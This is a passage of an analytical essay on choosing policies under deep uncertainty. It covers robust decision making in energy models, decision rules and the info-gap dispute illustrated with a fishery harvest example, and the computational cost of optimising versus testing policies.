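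They used the 1,611 futures to identify the parameters that mattered most for the spread of low-emission technology, and chose four: how fast costs fall with use, how much users learn from each other, how much they dislike risk, and how much their preferences differ. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth and ran the policies on a grid of values for the five, holding everything else at its average. For each point on the grid, they calculated each policy's regret, measured in total economic output from 1995 to 2045. Later summaries sometimes wrongly suggest that they compared the policies in all 1,611 futures.

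The tax alone did best when users were alike, learned little from each other and gained little from falling costs. The combination did best when these effects were larger, and the subsidy alone was never a good choice. Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only after obtaining these results, by working out which beliefs would justify each policy. They concluded that a policymaker should prefer the combination if the odds that the market failures matter are at least about 1 to 2.

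Like a one-at-a-time analysis, a grid that holds most parameters at their averages can miss combinations of parameter values. The researchers therefore ran another genetic search over the full ranges, looking for futures in which the tax alone did better, and found some among roughly 5,000 points. In most of these, users learned nothing from each other, or learned little and had identical preferences, which fitted the earlier pattern. But the tax also did better when energy costs had no effect on economic growth, a parameter the grid had not varied. At some other points, random variation was too large to tell which policy was better.

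The study makes a reasonable case that a subsidy can be worth adding under certain circumstances, which it identifies. Its evidence that those circumstances exist is weaker. Robalino and Lempert could compare their assumptions about falling costs with data on gas turbines, but they had no data on how much energy users learn from each other.

### Current practice in energy modelling

Computers are much faster than in 2000, and analysts can now test a policy in far more cases. In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) studied a global model of investment in power stations. They varied 30 inputs, half technical or economic and half policies. They ran the model 500 times, using a Latin hypercube sample, and fitted Gaussian processes to the results. These emulators, which are fast statistical substitutes for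 the full model, let them evaluate 20,000 cases for every policy.

Burton and colleagues began with a one-at-a-time analysis of forecasts. The lead time for building plants and connecting them to the grid mattered especially for the growth of wind and solar power, as did "cannibalisation", the fall in the value of this power as more of it reaches the market at the same hours. The importance of the inputs changed when the policies were set to different levels, and this kind of interaction makes a single central case misleading.

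They then held policies fixed and tested them for India in 2030 against three targets: a 55% share for renewables, power-sector emissions below 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and an average generating cost of no more than $68 per gigajoule. For each combination of policies, they calculated the share of cases that met each target.

Almost no cases met the targets for renewables or emissions when lead times were long, whatever the policy. When lead times were short, policies that restricted new fossil-fuel plants met both targets across a wide range of conditions. Subsidies combined with a carbon price met both targets in more than 60% of cases only when electricity demand, discount rates and cannibalisation were all low.

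The carbon price, however, pushed the generating cost above its limit in every case. Burton and colleagues report the three targets separately, so a policy with a carbon price can look robust on two of them, but it never performs acceptably if that means meeting all three. A policy of restricting fossil fuels and subsidising renewables avoids this problem, although it can still miss the cost target when discount rates are high.

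A policy can also change how much the uncertainty affects outcomes. Without further policies, India's power-sector emissions in 2050 ranged from 0 to 5,500 million tonnes a year. Halving the number of new fossil-fuel plants narrowed the range to 0 to 3,000 million, an effect that a forecast made under current policies could not have shown.

All these results come from one model with different inputs. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that their emulators reproduce any mistakes in its structure. For example, investors in the model compare the lifetime costs of technologies, whereas real investors look at expected profits, and this may make renewables seem too attractive. They also warn that their wide input ranges could exaggerate the benefits of strict policies. According to Elder and colleagues, most energy studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data. They consider this necessary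 but possibly insufficient for a large system, since the most important uncertainty may be something the model leaves out.

### How far the comparison holds

Boettiger's comparison fits the calculations well. Filling in a row of the table is an ordinary sensitivity analysis that holds the policy constant and varies the model, but choosing a policy requires more than this analysis.

Low sensitivity is not enough to recommend a policy. Closing the fishery gives a catch of zero in every model, so the catch is completely insensitive to r but always fails the catch standard. Among the four rates in the table, 0.10 has the steadiest catch, between 5 and 8.75 units, but it also fails the standard. The catch at 0.15 varies more but stays acceptable. The manager needs to know whether a change in the model pushes the result below a standard, which a measure of spread doesn't show.

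The share of models in which a policy passes also depends on how the analyst samples them. Suppose K is 100 and r lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the analyst spaces the values of r evenly, a harvest rate of 0.20 passes in 92% of cases and a rate of 0.10 in 80%. If the analyst spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.2 to 0.4 gets as many cases as the range from 0.4 to 0.8, the order reverses, with 0.20 passing in 84% and 0.10 in 89%. Both ways of sampling are defensible. Burton and colleagues say that their results describe scenarios and are not probabilities, but a ranking by share of cases passed still depends on which scenarios the analyst includes and how often. A rate such as 0.15 passes for every r in the range, so its share does not depend on how the analyst samples r.

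In a 2006 paper, RDM's developers, Lempert and others, write that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" and describe the method as a way of reducing a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. Mogensen and Thorstad quote this paper and therefore treat robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the policy that performs acceptably in the largest share of cases, as a separate principle that needs its own defence. Elder and colleagues go further and argue that using a model to prescribe what society should do is unjustified.

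Boettiger cites two works for the contrast between sensitivity analysis and optimisation. The first, a guide to management strategy evaluation by Punt and colleagues, describes the practice in fisheries. The second, *Integrating resilience thinking and optimisation for conservation* (Fischer, Peterson and colleagues, 2009), proposes optimising within the broader approach of resilience thinking, to combine the strengths of both. Resilience thinking studies how ecosystems and the people who depend on them cope with shocks and sudden changes. The paper's abstract doesn't mention sensitivity analysis, and its proposal supports using the two approaches together more than contrasting them. Robalino and Lempert did much the same when they optimised their taxes and subsidies in one model before testing them in others.

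The choice of standards can decide the result even when everyone agrees on the table. If the manager in the fishery example demanded two-thirds of the best catch instead of half, the fast-growing stock would require a harvest rate of at least 0.169, but the slow-growing stock would allow no more than 0.16. No constant rate would then pass in all three models.

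## What counts as acceptable, and whether this is still optimisation

A manager who has recorded the value of every policy under every model still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed many rules for this, most of which combine a policy's values across the models into a single score. In the formulas below, n is the number of candidate models and J(π, M) is, as before, the value of policy π in model M. J*(M) is the best value of any available policy in M. A(π, M) is 1 if π meets every minimum standard in M, and 0 if it doesn't.

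| Rule | Score for policy π | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing | Share of models passed: (1/n) Σ A(π, M) | Highest |
| Maximin | Worst case: min over M of J(π, M) | Highest |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret: max over M of [J*(M) − J(π, M)] | Lowest |
| Minimax relative regret | Largest regret as a share of the best: max over M of [J*(M) − J(π, M)] / J*(M) | Lowest |
| Equal-weight average | (1/n) Σ J(π, M) | Highest |

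Maximin is Wald's rule from the 1940s. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative. The equal-weight average goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace and the principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no grounds for thinking one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally likely.

For the four harvest rates tested earlier, with K = 100 units and r equal to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8, the scores based on long-run catch are these:

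| Harvest rate | Worst catch | Largest regret | Largest relative regret | Average catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 11.25 | 56% | 7.08 |
| 0.15 | 3.75 | 7.81 | 39% | 8.44 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 8.33 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 6.67 |

The maximin rule selects a rate of 0.10. The slow-growing stock gives the lowest catch at every rate, so a manager who follows this rule can ignore the other two models and optimise for the worst one.

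Minimax regret gives a rate of 0.20, which wipes out the slow stock. The slow stock can never yield more than 5 units a year, so losing it entirely counts as a regret of only 5, while fishing the fast stock too gently can produce a regret more than twice as large. Allowing other constant rates doesn't help, because the largest regret is 5 at every rate from 0.20 to about 0.34 and higher everywhere else. Under relative regret, losing any stock counts as a 100% loss, and the resulting rate is 0.15. The average also gives 0.15, but only by a small margin.

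Starr's domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, avoids choosing one set of weights. It considers every way of dividing probability among the models, counts them all equally, and asks how often each policy comes out best:

D(π) = the share of all probability assignments (p₁, …, pₙ) under which π has the highest p₁J(π, M₁) + … + pₙJ(π, Mₙ)

Among the four rates, 0.15 has the highest expected catch under 33% of the assignments, 0.20 under 30%, 0.40 under 26% and 0.10 under 11%.

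### An average that accepts extinction

The average looks fairly cautious here only because the list is short. If the manager can set any constant rate, the average catch has two peaks. One is at a rate of about 0.171, where all three stocks survive and the average is 8.57 units. The other is at about 0.267, where the slow stock dies out but the other two yield enough extra fish to raise the average to 8.89. A manager who maximises the average therefore accepts extinction in one model out of three for a gain of less than 4%.

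An optimiser can reply that the utility function is wrong, because a manager who cares about extinction should not measure utility by catch alone and should subtract a penalty whenever a stock dies out. In this example, any penalty above about 0.95 units of catch a year moves the best rate from 0.267 to 0.171, which still leaves the slow stock at only 14 units. If the penalty applies to any stock below 20 units, a penalty above about 1.07 moves the best rate to 0.16, and larger penalties leave it there.

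I think this reply works for the example, and the optimiser needs only a rough figure for the penalty. But the manager has to set the 20-unit limit first. Once that limit is in the utility function, the optimiser relies on the same judgement as the manager who tests policies against a minimum standard.

### Moving the threshold

Robust satisficing depends just as heavily on numbers that the manager supplies. Suppose the only standard is a minimum catch, the same in every model. Raising that minimum from 5 to 20 units moves the choice from the most cautious rate to the most reckless one. At 5 units, 0.10 is the only rate on the list that passes in all three models. At 10 units, 0.20 passes in two models, more than any other rate. At 20 units, only 0.40 passes in any model, and only if the stock grows fast.

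*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) classifies measures of robustness by how risk-averse they are, and treats satisficing with a very demanding threshold as highly risk-averse. The fishery example shows that the opposite can happen. When policies can meet the standard only under the most favourable model, satisficing favours whichever policy does best under that model.

A standard set as a share of the best catch in each model is different, because in each model some policy can always meet it. The range of harvest rates that pass in all three models, about 0.117 to 0.16 under the earlier standards, shrinks as the manager demands more than half the best catch. Raising the rate brings the fast stock's catch closer to its best level but moves the slow stock's catch further from its best. At a rate of 0.16, both stocks yield 64% of their best catch, which is the highest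 share any constant rate can achieve in all three models.

A policy that always reaches at least 64% of the best catch never has a relative regret above 36%. The rate that guarantees the highest share, 0.16, is therefore also the minimax relative regret choice. A manager who keeps raising the standard until one policy is left has solved an optimisation problem. If the standard is a fixed catch instead, the same process leads to maximin, because 5 units is the most that any rate guarantees in all three models. Satisficing differs from these rules only if the manager stops at a level that several policies can reach.

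If the manager demands 75% of the best catch, no rate passes in every model. The rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 each pass in two models and fail in one, so robust satisficing cannot separate them. But at 0.15 the fast stock yields 12.2 units instead of the required 15, whereas at 0.20 the slow stock dies out. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure this difference, so the manager needs another rule to choose among the rates.

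### When the measures agree

The choice of rule may matter a great deal or hardly at all. McPhail and colleagues divide the calculation of a robustness measure into three steps. Analysts first decide what to record in each scenario, such as raw performance, regret or whether the policy passes. They then select the scenarios that count, which may be all of them, only the worst, or a few percentiles. Finally, they combine the results, for instance by averaging them or measuring their spread. McPhail and colleagues expected two measures to rank policies alike when their steps are similar and when one policy consistently beats another across the scenarios.

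McPhail and colleagues checked this with 72 water-supply plans for southern Adelaide in Australia, 19 rules for operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta. The number of scenarios ranged from 28 for Lake Como to 3,000 for the imaginary river. The three cases had five objectives in total, such as reliable irrigation and few flood deaths. For each objective, they checked whether two measures ranked every pair of policies in the same order.

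The equal-weight average and minimax regret ranked 89% to 100% of pairs the same way, depending on the objective. The average and maximin agreed on at least 90% of pairs for four of the five objectives, but on only 41% for Adelaide's water supply. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal while the average did not. Much of this disagreement consists of ties rather than reversals. The average agreed with a measure of how sharply peaked the results are on only 9% to 47% of pairs. The way analysts combined the results mattered more than the other two steps.

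These figures give limited guidance on satisficing, because the comparison doesn't include the share of scenarios passed. (McPhail and colleagues call that share Starr's domain criterion, though it differs from the criterion defined above.) McPhail and colleagues cite a 2015 study of water systems by Jonathan Herman and others, which compared two regret measures with two satisficing ones and found that the choice of measure could significantly change the preferred plan. All the policies in the McPhail comparison had come from earlier optimisations. An unfiltered list of proposals would probably contain some clear failures that most measures rank last, so the measures would agree more.

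McPhail and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the decision. Satisficing suits decisions with a firm requirement, such as a city's water supply meeting demand. Regret suits decisions where overspending is a concern, and raw performance suits those where more is always better. In the fishery, the 20-unit stock is a firm requirement, but a larger catch is always better. A manager can require the stock standard to be met in every model, which rules out any rate above 0.16, and rank the remaining rates by catch. The best rate is then 0.16 by the average, minimax regret and minimax relative regret, and it remains 0.10 only by maximin. The measures gave different results earlier mostly because some allowed a larger catch in other models to make up for losing the slow stock.

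### The info-gap dispute

Info-gap decision theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures robustness as a distance. The manager starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a policy stops giving acceptable results. If U(α) contains every model within a distance α of the estimate, and J_c is the lowest acceptable value, the robustness radius is

α̂(π) = the largest α for which J(π, M) ≥ J_c in every model M in U(α)

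Suppose the best estimate of r is 0.4 and the manager needs a catch of 7 units. A harvest rate of 0.40 fails even if the estimate is right. A rate of 0.15 delivers the catch as long as r is at least 0.281, so its radius is about 0.119. The radius is only 0.092 for a rate of 0.20 and 0.067 for 0.10, so the manager chooses 0.15.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects mainly that this is maximin under another name and that it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. Sniedovich (2022) dates both objections to a 2006 report and recalls that Ben-Haim attended two lectures on them in 2007. The dispute was still going on in 2022.

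Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, supports the maximin charge with a short proof. In the proof, the manager chooses a policy and a radius α, and an opponent called Nature then picks the worst model in U(α). The manager's payoff is α if the policy gives an acceptable result under that model, and minus infinity if it doesn't. The best payoff the manager can guarantee is the largest α at which Nature can't cause a failure, which is the robustness radius.

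Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can't be identical because they sometimes lead to different decisions. Suppose the manager believes that r lies within 0.2 of the estimate and needs a catch of 7 units. Maximin applied to the catch picks a rate of 0.10, which guarantees 5 units, more than any other rate does. The info-gap manager picks 0.15 because no rate guarantees 7 units over the whole range, and 0.15 delivers them over the widest range around the estimate.

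Both arguments are correct, because they concern different payoffs. Ben-Haim compares info-gap with a maximin rule for the catch, while Sniedovich's proof uses a maximin rule for the radius. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as maximin by assuming suitable beliefs. For instance, an observer could explain the choice of 0.15 by supposing that the manager expects an error of at most 0.119. But Ben-Haim points out that managers can't adjust their own beliefs to make the worst case acceptable.

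The objection about the neighbourhood of the estimate is more serious. Sniedovich argued in 2007 that focusing on this neighbourhood makes info-gap "thoroughly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess. According to *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, the robustness radius is equivalent to the radius of stability, an established measure of the distance from a starting point to the nearest failure.

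Info-gap can select a policy that fails in part of the plausible range over one that passes throughout it. In the fishery example, suppose the standards are again half the best catch and a stock of 20 units, and the estimate of r is still 0.4. A harvest rate of 0.10 is acceptable for any r from 0.125 to about 0.68, so its radius is 0.275. The range for 0.15 is wider, from about 0.19 to 1.02, but its radius is only 0.21 because its lower limit is closer to the estimate. Info-gap therefore selects 0.10, although 0.10 fails above about 0.68 and 0.15 passes throughout the plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8. With an estimate of 0.6 it would select 0.15, and with 0.7 it would select 0.20.

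Ben-Haim accepts that a different best guess will usually change the decision, but he denies that the analysis is local. He argues that U(α) usually grows without limit as α increases, and that the manager never has to say how large the error might be. But the calculation stops at the first failure, so acceptable results further away don't affect the radius. McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison for this reason, and also because it assumes that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor.

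Ben-Haim's proxy theorems show that, under certain conditions, a policy with a larger radius is also more likely to succeed. The fishery meets such a condition when the only standard is a catch of 7 units. A policy can then fail only if r is too low, so one with a larger radius succeeds wherever one with a smaller radius does, and is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities. With both standards, a policy can also fail because r is too high, and the guarantee no longer holds. The rate of 0.10 has the larger radius, but 0.15 is more likely to pass if r can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

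### Optimisation under another name

The maximin charge resembles a wider objection that robustness is just optimisation with a new label. The argument has three premises when applied to robust satisficing.

The first premise is that robust satisficing scores each policy and chooses the one with the highest score. Boettiger's remark about minimising regret rests on the same idea. He adds that managers who minimise regret are just as exposed to bad outcomes if they select their models only by forecasting skill.

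The next premise is that this score is an expected utility. If a policy passes in two models out of three, its score is two-thirds. That is also its expected utility if each model has a probability of one-third, a pass is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the equivalence to a 1972 paper by Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta on planning in stages. In that paper, an early decision dᵢ limits the long-run plans that remain possible, and its robustness is

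robustness of dᵢ = (number of acceptable plans still open after dᵢ) / (number of acceptable plans at the start)

If ten long-run plans are acceptable and a first step leaves six of them open, the step has a robustness of 0.6. Rosenhead and his colleagues noted that ranking decisions by robustness is the same as applying Laplace's rule with a utility of 1 for acceptable plans and 0 for the rest.

The last premise is that choosing the policy with the highest expected utility is optimising. It follows that robust satisficing is optimisation with equal weights and an unusual utility function.

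The arithmetic in the first two premises is hard to dispute, but Mogensen and Thorstad question how much the last premise proves. They accept that robust satisficing maximises something, but they call this a shallow sense of maximisation that also applies to simple rules of thumb. Someone choosing between two flats might count the features on which each is better and take the flat with the higher count. This maximises the count, but few people would call it optimising in any demanding sense.

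The objection is still useful because it shows that a manager who ranks policies this way counts every model equally and treats a catch just below the standard as no better than extinction. An optimiser who stated that utility function openly would have trouble defending it.

The argument doesn't cover every use of testing. A manager who wants to know whether a rate of 0.15 passes in every model doesn't need weights or a ranking. Viability theory, which Boettiger mentions, also looks for policies that keep a system within set limits rather than for the best policy. The manager needs weights only when no policy passes in every model and they have to decide which failures to accept. Info-gap avoids equal weights in a different way. Ben-Haim stresses that it assumes nothing about how likely any model is, and that even a uniform distribution would imply more knowledge than the manager has.

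### Whether counting models assumes probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing as a rule for choosing: it may depend on probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out, and a concern for robustness doesn't by itself explain why anyone should settle for acceptable results.

Robustness is attractive because a policy that is best under one person's best guess may be disastrous under other probability assignments that the evidence allows. Philosophers often represent such evidence by a set of probability assignments, which they compare to a committee whose members disagree. Several standard rules let one or two members decide. One of these rules permits any policy that is best according to at least one member. In the carbon tax study by Robalino and Lempert, it would probably permit the tax, the subsidy and the combination. A rule that required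 a policy to be best according to every member would permit none of the three.

People seem to want a policy that more of the committee supports. But a committee of this kind usually has infinitely many members, so saying that "more" of them support a policy requires a way to measure parts of the set. That measure looks like a second-order probability, meaning a probability that a given probability assignment is the right one. Savage pointed out that second-order probabilities reduce to ordinary ones, which leaves a single probability assignment again. For example, if a manager thinks the right probability of slow growth is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the manager's own probability of slow growth is 30%.

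Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the measure need not be a probability. A probability measure applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. But on a view held by the philosopher James Joyce, among others, poor evidence can justify a whole set of probability assignments without making any one of them correct. The size of the subset that supports a policy then measures how much support the policy has within the set, not how likely the subset is to contain the correct assignment.

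Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is. Researchers who work on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct assignment exists but nobody knows it. A more serious problem is that most applications of Robust Decision Making count possible states of the world instead of probability assignments. Exactly one of those states is the true one, so a measure over them behaves just like a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of covertly introducing probabilities "harder to evade" in these applications.

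A manager who counts values of r is in this situation, because the stock has only one growth rate. A defender could say that every candidate model is a simplification and none is true. The share of models a policy passes would then not be the probability of anything. I think this fairly answers the formal objection, but it leaves open why each model should count equally, and the ranking may depend on that.

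### Why settle for acceptable

On the second challenge, Mogensen and Thorstad note that robustness doesn't require satisficing. Starr's criterion also favours policies that do well under many probability assignments, but it counts only those under which a policy is best. Simon's argument for satisficing doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. A manager with a finished table can compare all the policies.

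Their own defence draws on voting theory, treating each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's criterion then corresponds to plurality voting, in which each voter supports only a favourite, and robust satisficing to approval voting, in which each voter supports every option that is good enough.

Plurality voting can split the vote between similar policies. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot instead offers two versions of the combination, one with a more generous subsidy, each may get 30% of the vote, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this because most people who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other.

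The same thing happens in the fishery under Starr's criterion. With four candidate rates, 0.15 wins with 33%. If someone adds 0.16, a near copy of the winner, the share for 0.15 falls to 21% and 0.16 receives 15%. The winner is then 0.20, with 27%, which wipes out the slow stock. This matters more for policies than for elections, because analysts can divide any policy into as many slightly different versions as they like.

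Approval voting gives this protection only if the meaning of "good enough" doesn't depend on which options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend fixed thresholds and reject the regret thresholds common in Robust Decision Making. Suppose the standard is half the best catch achieved by any rate on the list. With all four rates listed, 0.10 fails in the fast model, as before. If someone removes 0.40, the best listed catch in that model drops from 20 to 15 units and the standard from 10 to 7.5, so 0.10 passes in every model. Comparing each rate with the best possible constant rate, as in the earlier table, prevents this unless someone proposes a different kind of rule that does better.

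Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to vote-splitting. They also argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if people then learned that nothing could have prevented it. Regret would be small in that case, because no available policy would have done better.

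This is a strong argument for a fixed limit on the stock but a weaker one for a fixed standard for the catch. The slow stock can't yield more than 5 units at any constant rate. A fixed standard of 5 units lets the worst model determine the policy, even though the fast stock could yield four times as much. A standard of 8 units fails every policy in the slow model, which then has no influence on the ranking. Rates of 0.15 and 0.20 would then tie at two passes each, although one of them destroys the slow stock. A standard relative to the best catch avoids both problems, but it depends somewhat on which policies are available.

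Mogensen and Thorstad concede that their defence of satisficing as a response to deep uncertainty is incomplete. They show that approval voting beats plurality voting in one important respect, but other voting methods that need no threshold may be better than both. They call this possibility the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing.

Direct replies to their argument seem to be scarce. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* instead defends methods for deep uncertainty as rules of thumb that suit many kinds of institution. On this view, working well in practice matters more than having a proof from first principles. Mogensen and Thorstad doubted that evidence of practical success would be available for long-term policy, because nobody has yet seen how the decisions turn out. That problem is less severe for a fishery, where managers can see the results of a catch limit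 within years.

The same paper points out that satisficing is harder for groups. One person can usually decide what is good enough, but people with different interests may disagree about the amounts, or even about which outcomes should count. A fleet and a conservation group could accept every number in the fishery table and still disagree about whether the minimum stock should be 20 units or 40. At 40 units, the slow stock allows a harvest rate of at most 0.12.

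## What is cheap and what is costly to compute

Every rule for choosing among policies requires computing a table of results. Boettiger argues for testing policies partly because analysts can test a policy on simulations that are too complex for calculating the optimal one. The difference is small in the harvest examples so far, because testing a constant rate in a logistic stock takes a line of algebra and optimising it takes not much more. With several species, imperfect surveys or many candidate models, optimising gets harder much faster than testing does.

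### The number of states

A manager who chooses among 10 catches every year for 50 years faces 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Stochastic dynamic programming avoids trying them all because the best catch from a stock of 600 tonnes in a given year is the same however the stock reached that size. The algorithm needs to find only one best catch for each state and year, so its computing time depends on the number of states.

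If the analyst divides each variable into 100 levels, one fish stock has 100 states, two stocks have 10,000 and five have 10 billion. The work grows even faster, because the algorithm compares every catch for every state, and for each catch it averages over the possible next states. With one stock and 100 possible catches, this takes a million operations for each year the algorithm steps back. With five stocks and still 100 catches, it can take 10²² operations, or about 300,000 years on a computer that does a billion a second. Programmers can greatly reduce the work by skipping next states that are practically impossible, but each added species still multiplies it, a problem Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

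Fishery models reach this limit quickly. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, simulate walleye, a North American freshwater fish, with a separate count for each of 20 age classes. Dividing each count into 100 levels would give 10⁴⁰ states for this single species.

### Hardness results

Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how the time needed to solve it grows with the size of its description. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm can solve it in time bounded by a polynomial in that size. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is hard for a class if it is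 at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problems need more than polynomial time, but most computer scientists expect that they do.

A Markov decision process is a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, as in the logistic fishery. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis classified the difficulty of these problems in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the manager observes the state exactly, computing the optimal policy is P-complete, so it takes time polynomial in the number of states. That doesn't help much when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of species. If the manager observes the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the manager observes nothing and has to fix all the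 actions in advance, it is NP-complete. They also showed that under partial observation, even carrying out an optimal policy year by year probably can't be done efficiently, however much the manager computes beforehand.

Real fisheries are partially observed. A manager with a noisy survey doesn't know which of 100 possible stock sizes is the true one, and the best catch depends on the probability of each. Even if the analyst rounds these probabilities to the nearest 10%, there are about 43 trillion ways to spread them over the 100 sizes.

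Having several candidate models causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a manager gives two models equal weight and wants the single rule for setting the catch from the stock size that has the highest average value. Dynamic programming can no longer find the best catch at 600 tonnes without considering earlier years, because the right compromise depends on how often the stock reaches 600 tonnes under each model, which depends on the catches at every other stock size. This problem is NP-hard, a result that *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) credits to Steimle and colleagues, among others. The paper offers an approximate method that improves one part of the policy at a time. If the manager may also use past observations to infer which model is right, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, because the identity of the model is then a hidden part of the state.

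Averaging over models inside the Bellman equation, as Boettiger and colleagues did, avoids this difficulty by treating the growth curve as something that can change at random every year rather than as one fixed but unknown curve.

A cautious manager may prefer the policy with the best worst case over a whole set of models. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that for general sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so the difficulty affects testing as well as optimising. An analyst can find the worst of 50 models by running the policy on each, which takes 50 times as much computation as running it on one, but a worse model may lie between them.

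The problem gets easier if the set of models is rectangular, which means that the worst case may combine the worst behaviour at each stock size, even if no single model has them all. Suppose there are two candidate models, a slow one with r = 0.2 and K = 140 units and a fast one with r = 0.8 and K = 60 units. A stock of 10 units grows by 1.9 units in the slow model and 6.7 in the fast one, while a stock of 55 units grows by 6.7 in the slow model and 3.7 in the fast one. The rectangular worst case uses the lower growth at each size, 1.9 units at 10 and 3.7 at 55, so the manager prepares for a stock that neither model describes.

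Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proved that a fixed policy's worst case can be found in polynomial time when the set of candidate models is rectangular in both states and actions and defined by linear inequalities. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given worst-case value is then in NP. According to Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), rectangular sets are the only ones that are tractable for every choice of rewards. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, found one class of non-rectangular sets for which they could compute a fixed policy's worst case in polynomial time, but for non-rectangular sets in general, even approximating it is NP-hard.

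All these results concern the hardest instances of each problem, and the problem for a particular fishery may be easy. For example, Reed's constant-escapement rule solves a stochastic harvesting problem with one derivative. The results also concern exact answers or, in the last case, approximations with a guarantee. A computer may still find a good policy, even if nobody can prove it is the best.

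### What a test costs

The work in a test is a simple product:

policies × models × runs × years × cost per step

Testing 10 policies on 50 models, with 1,000 runs of 50 years for each pair, takes 25 million one-year steps. At one second per step, that is about 290 days on one processor. The runs are independent, so 1,000 processors can finish in about seven hours. Adding species changes only the time per step. If every species affects every other, a step in a five-species model may take 25 times as long as a step in a one-species model, whereas a grid for five species has 100 million times as many states as a grid for one.

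Testing takes this little computation only because the analyst accepts an estimate from simulation, which samples the possible futures. An exact answer has to account for all of them. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers partially observed problems and policies with a short description. Calculating the exact expected result of one such policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that includes questions about whether more than half of a huge number of cases meet some condition.

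The error of the estimate is easy to calculate. If a stock collapses with probability p, and the analyst estimates p by the share of N independent runs that end in collapse, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The number of state variables doesn't appear in this formula. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.01, whether the model has one species or fifty. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

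Rare events are much harder to measure. If the probability of collapse is 0.001, the standard error with 1,000 runs is as large as the probability itself, and there is a 37% chance that the analyst sees no collapse at all. Reducing the error to a tenth of the probability takes about 100,000 runs. Punt and colleagues therefore warn against standards such as a 0.1% yearly probability of overfishing. They report 10,000 runs for each trial of the Pacific sardine rules but only 100 for the rules on hunting bowhead whales in the Arctic. If the true risk is 5%, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 2.2 with 100. More runs reduce the sampling error but do not correct errors in the model.

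Analysts can compare two policies more precisely than they can measure either one. Punt and colleagues recommend using the same random numbers for every policy, so that all of them face the same good and bad years and the same survey errors. This technique is known as common random numbers. If A and B are the catches under two policies in the same run, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

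The last term is zero when each policy has its own random numbers. If the policies share them and their catches have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference falls to a tenth of its value with separate numbers. A hundred runs with shared numbers then estimate the difference as precisely as 1,000 runs with separate ones.

### When the test itself is slow

The number of models or the computing time per step can make the total computation unmanageable. Eight uncertain factors at three levels each make 6,561 models. Punt and colleagues consider running every combination clearly desirable but often impossible. Analysts more commonly choose a base level for each factor and change one factor at a time, which takes 17 models in this example. They may add a few models in which several factors change together. This design requires a manageable amount of computation but,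 like one-at-a-time analyses generally, can miss harmful combinations.

The computing time per step depends on the policy as well as on the simulated fish. Many fishery policies begin by fitting a statistical model of the stock to all the data so far, so a faithful simulation has to repeat the fit in every simulated year. Punt and colleagues cite the policy for walleye pollock in the Gulf of Alaska, for which 100 simulations of 45 years each took over three weeks on a fast desktop computer, or about seven minutes per simulated year. At this speed, the 25 million steps in the earlier example would take about 320 years on one machine.

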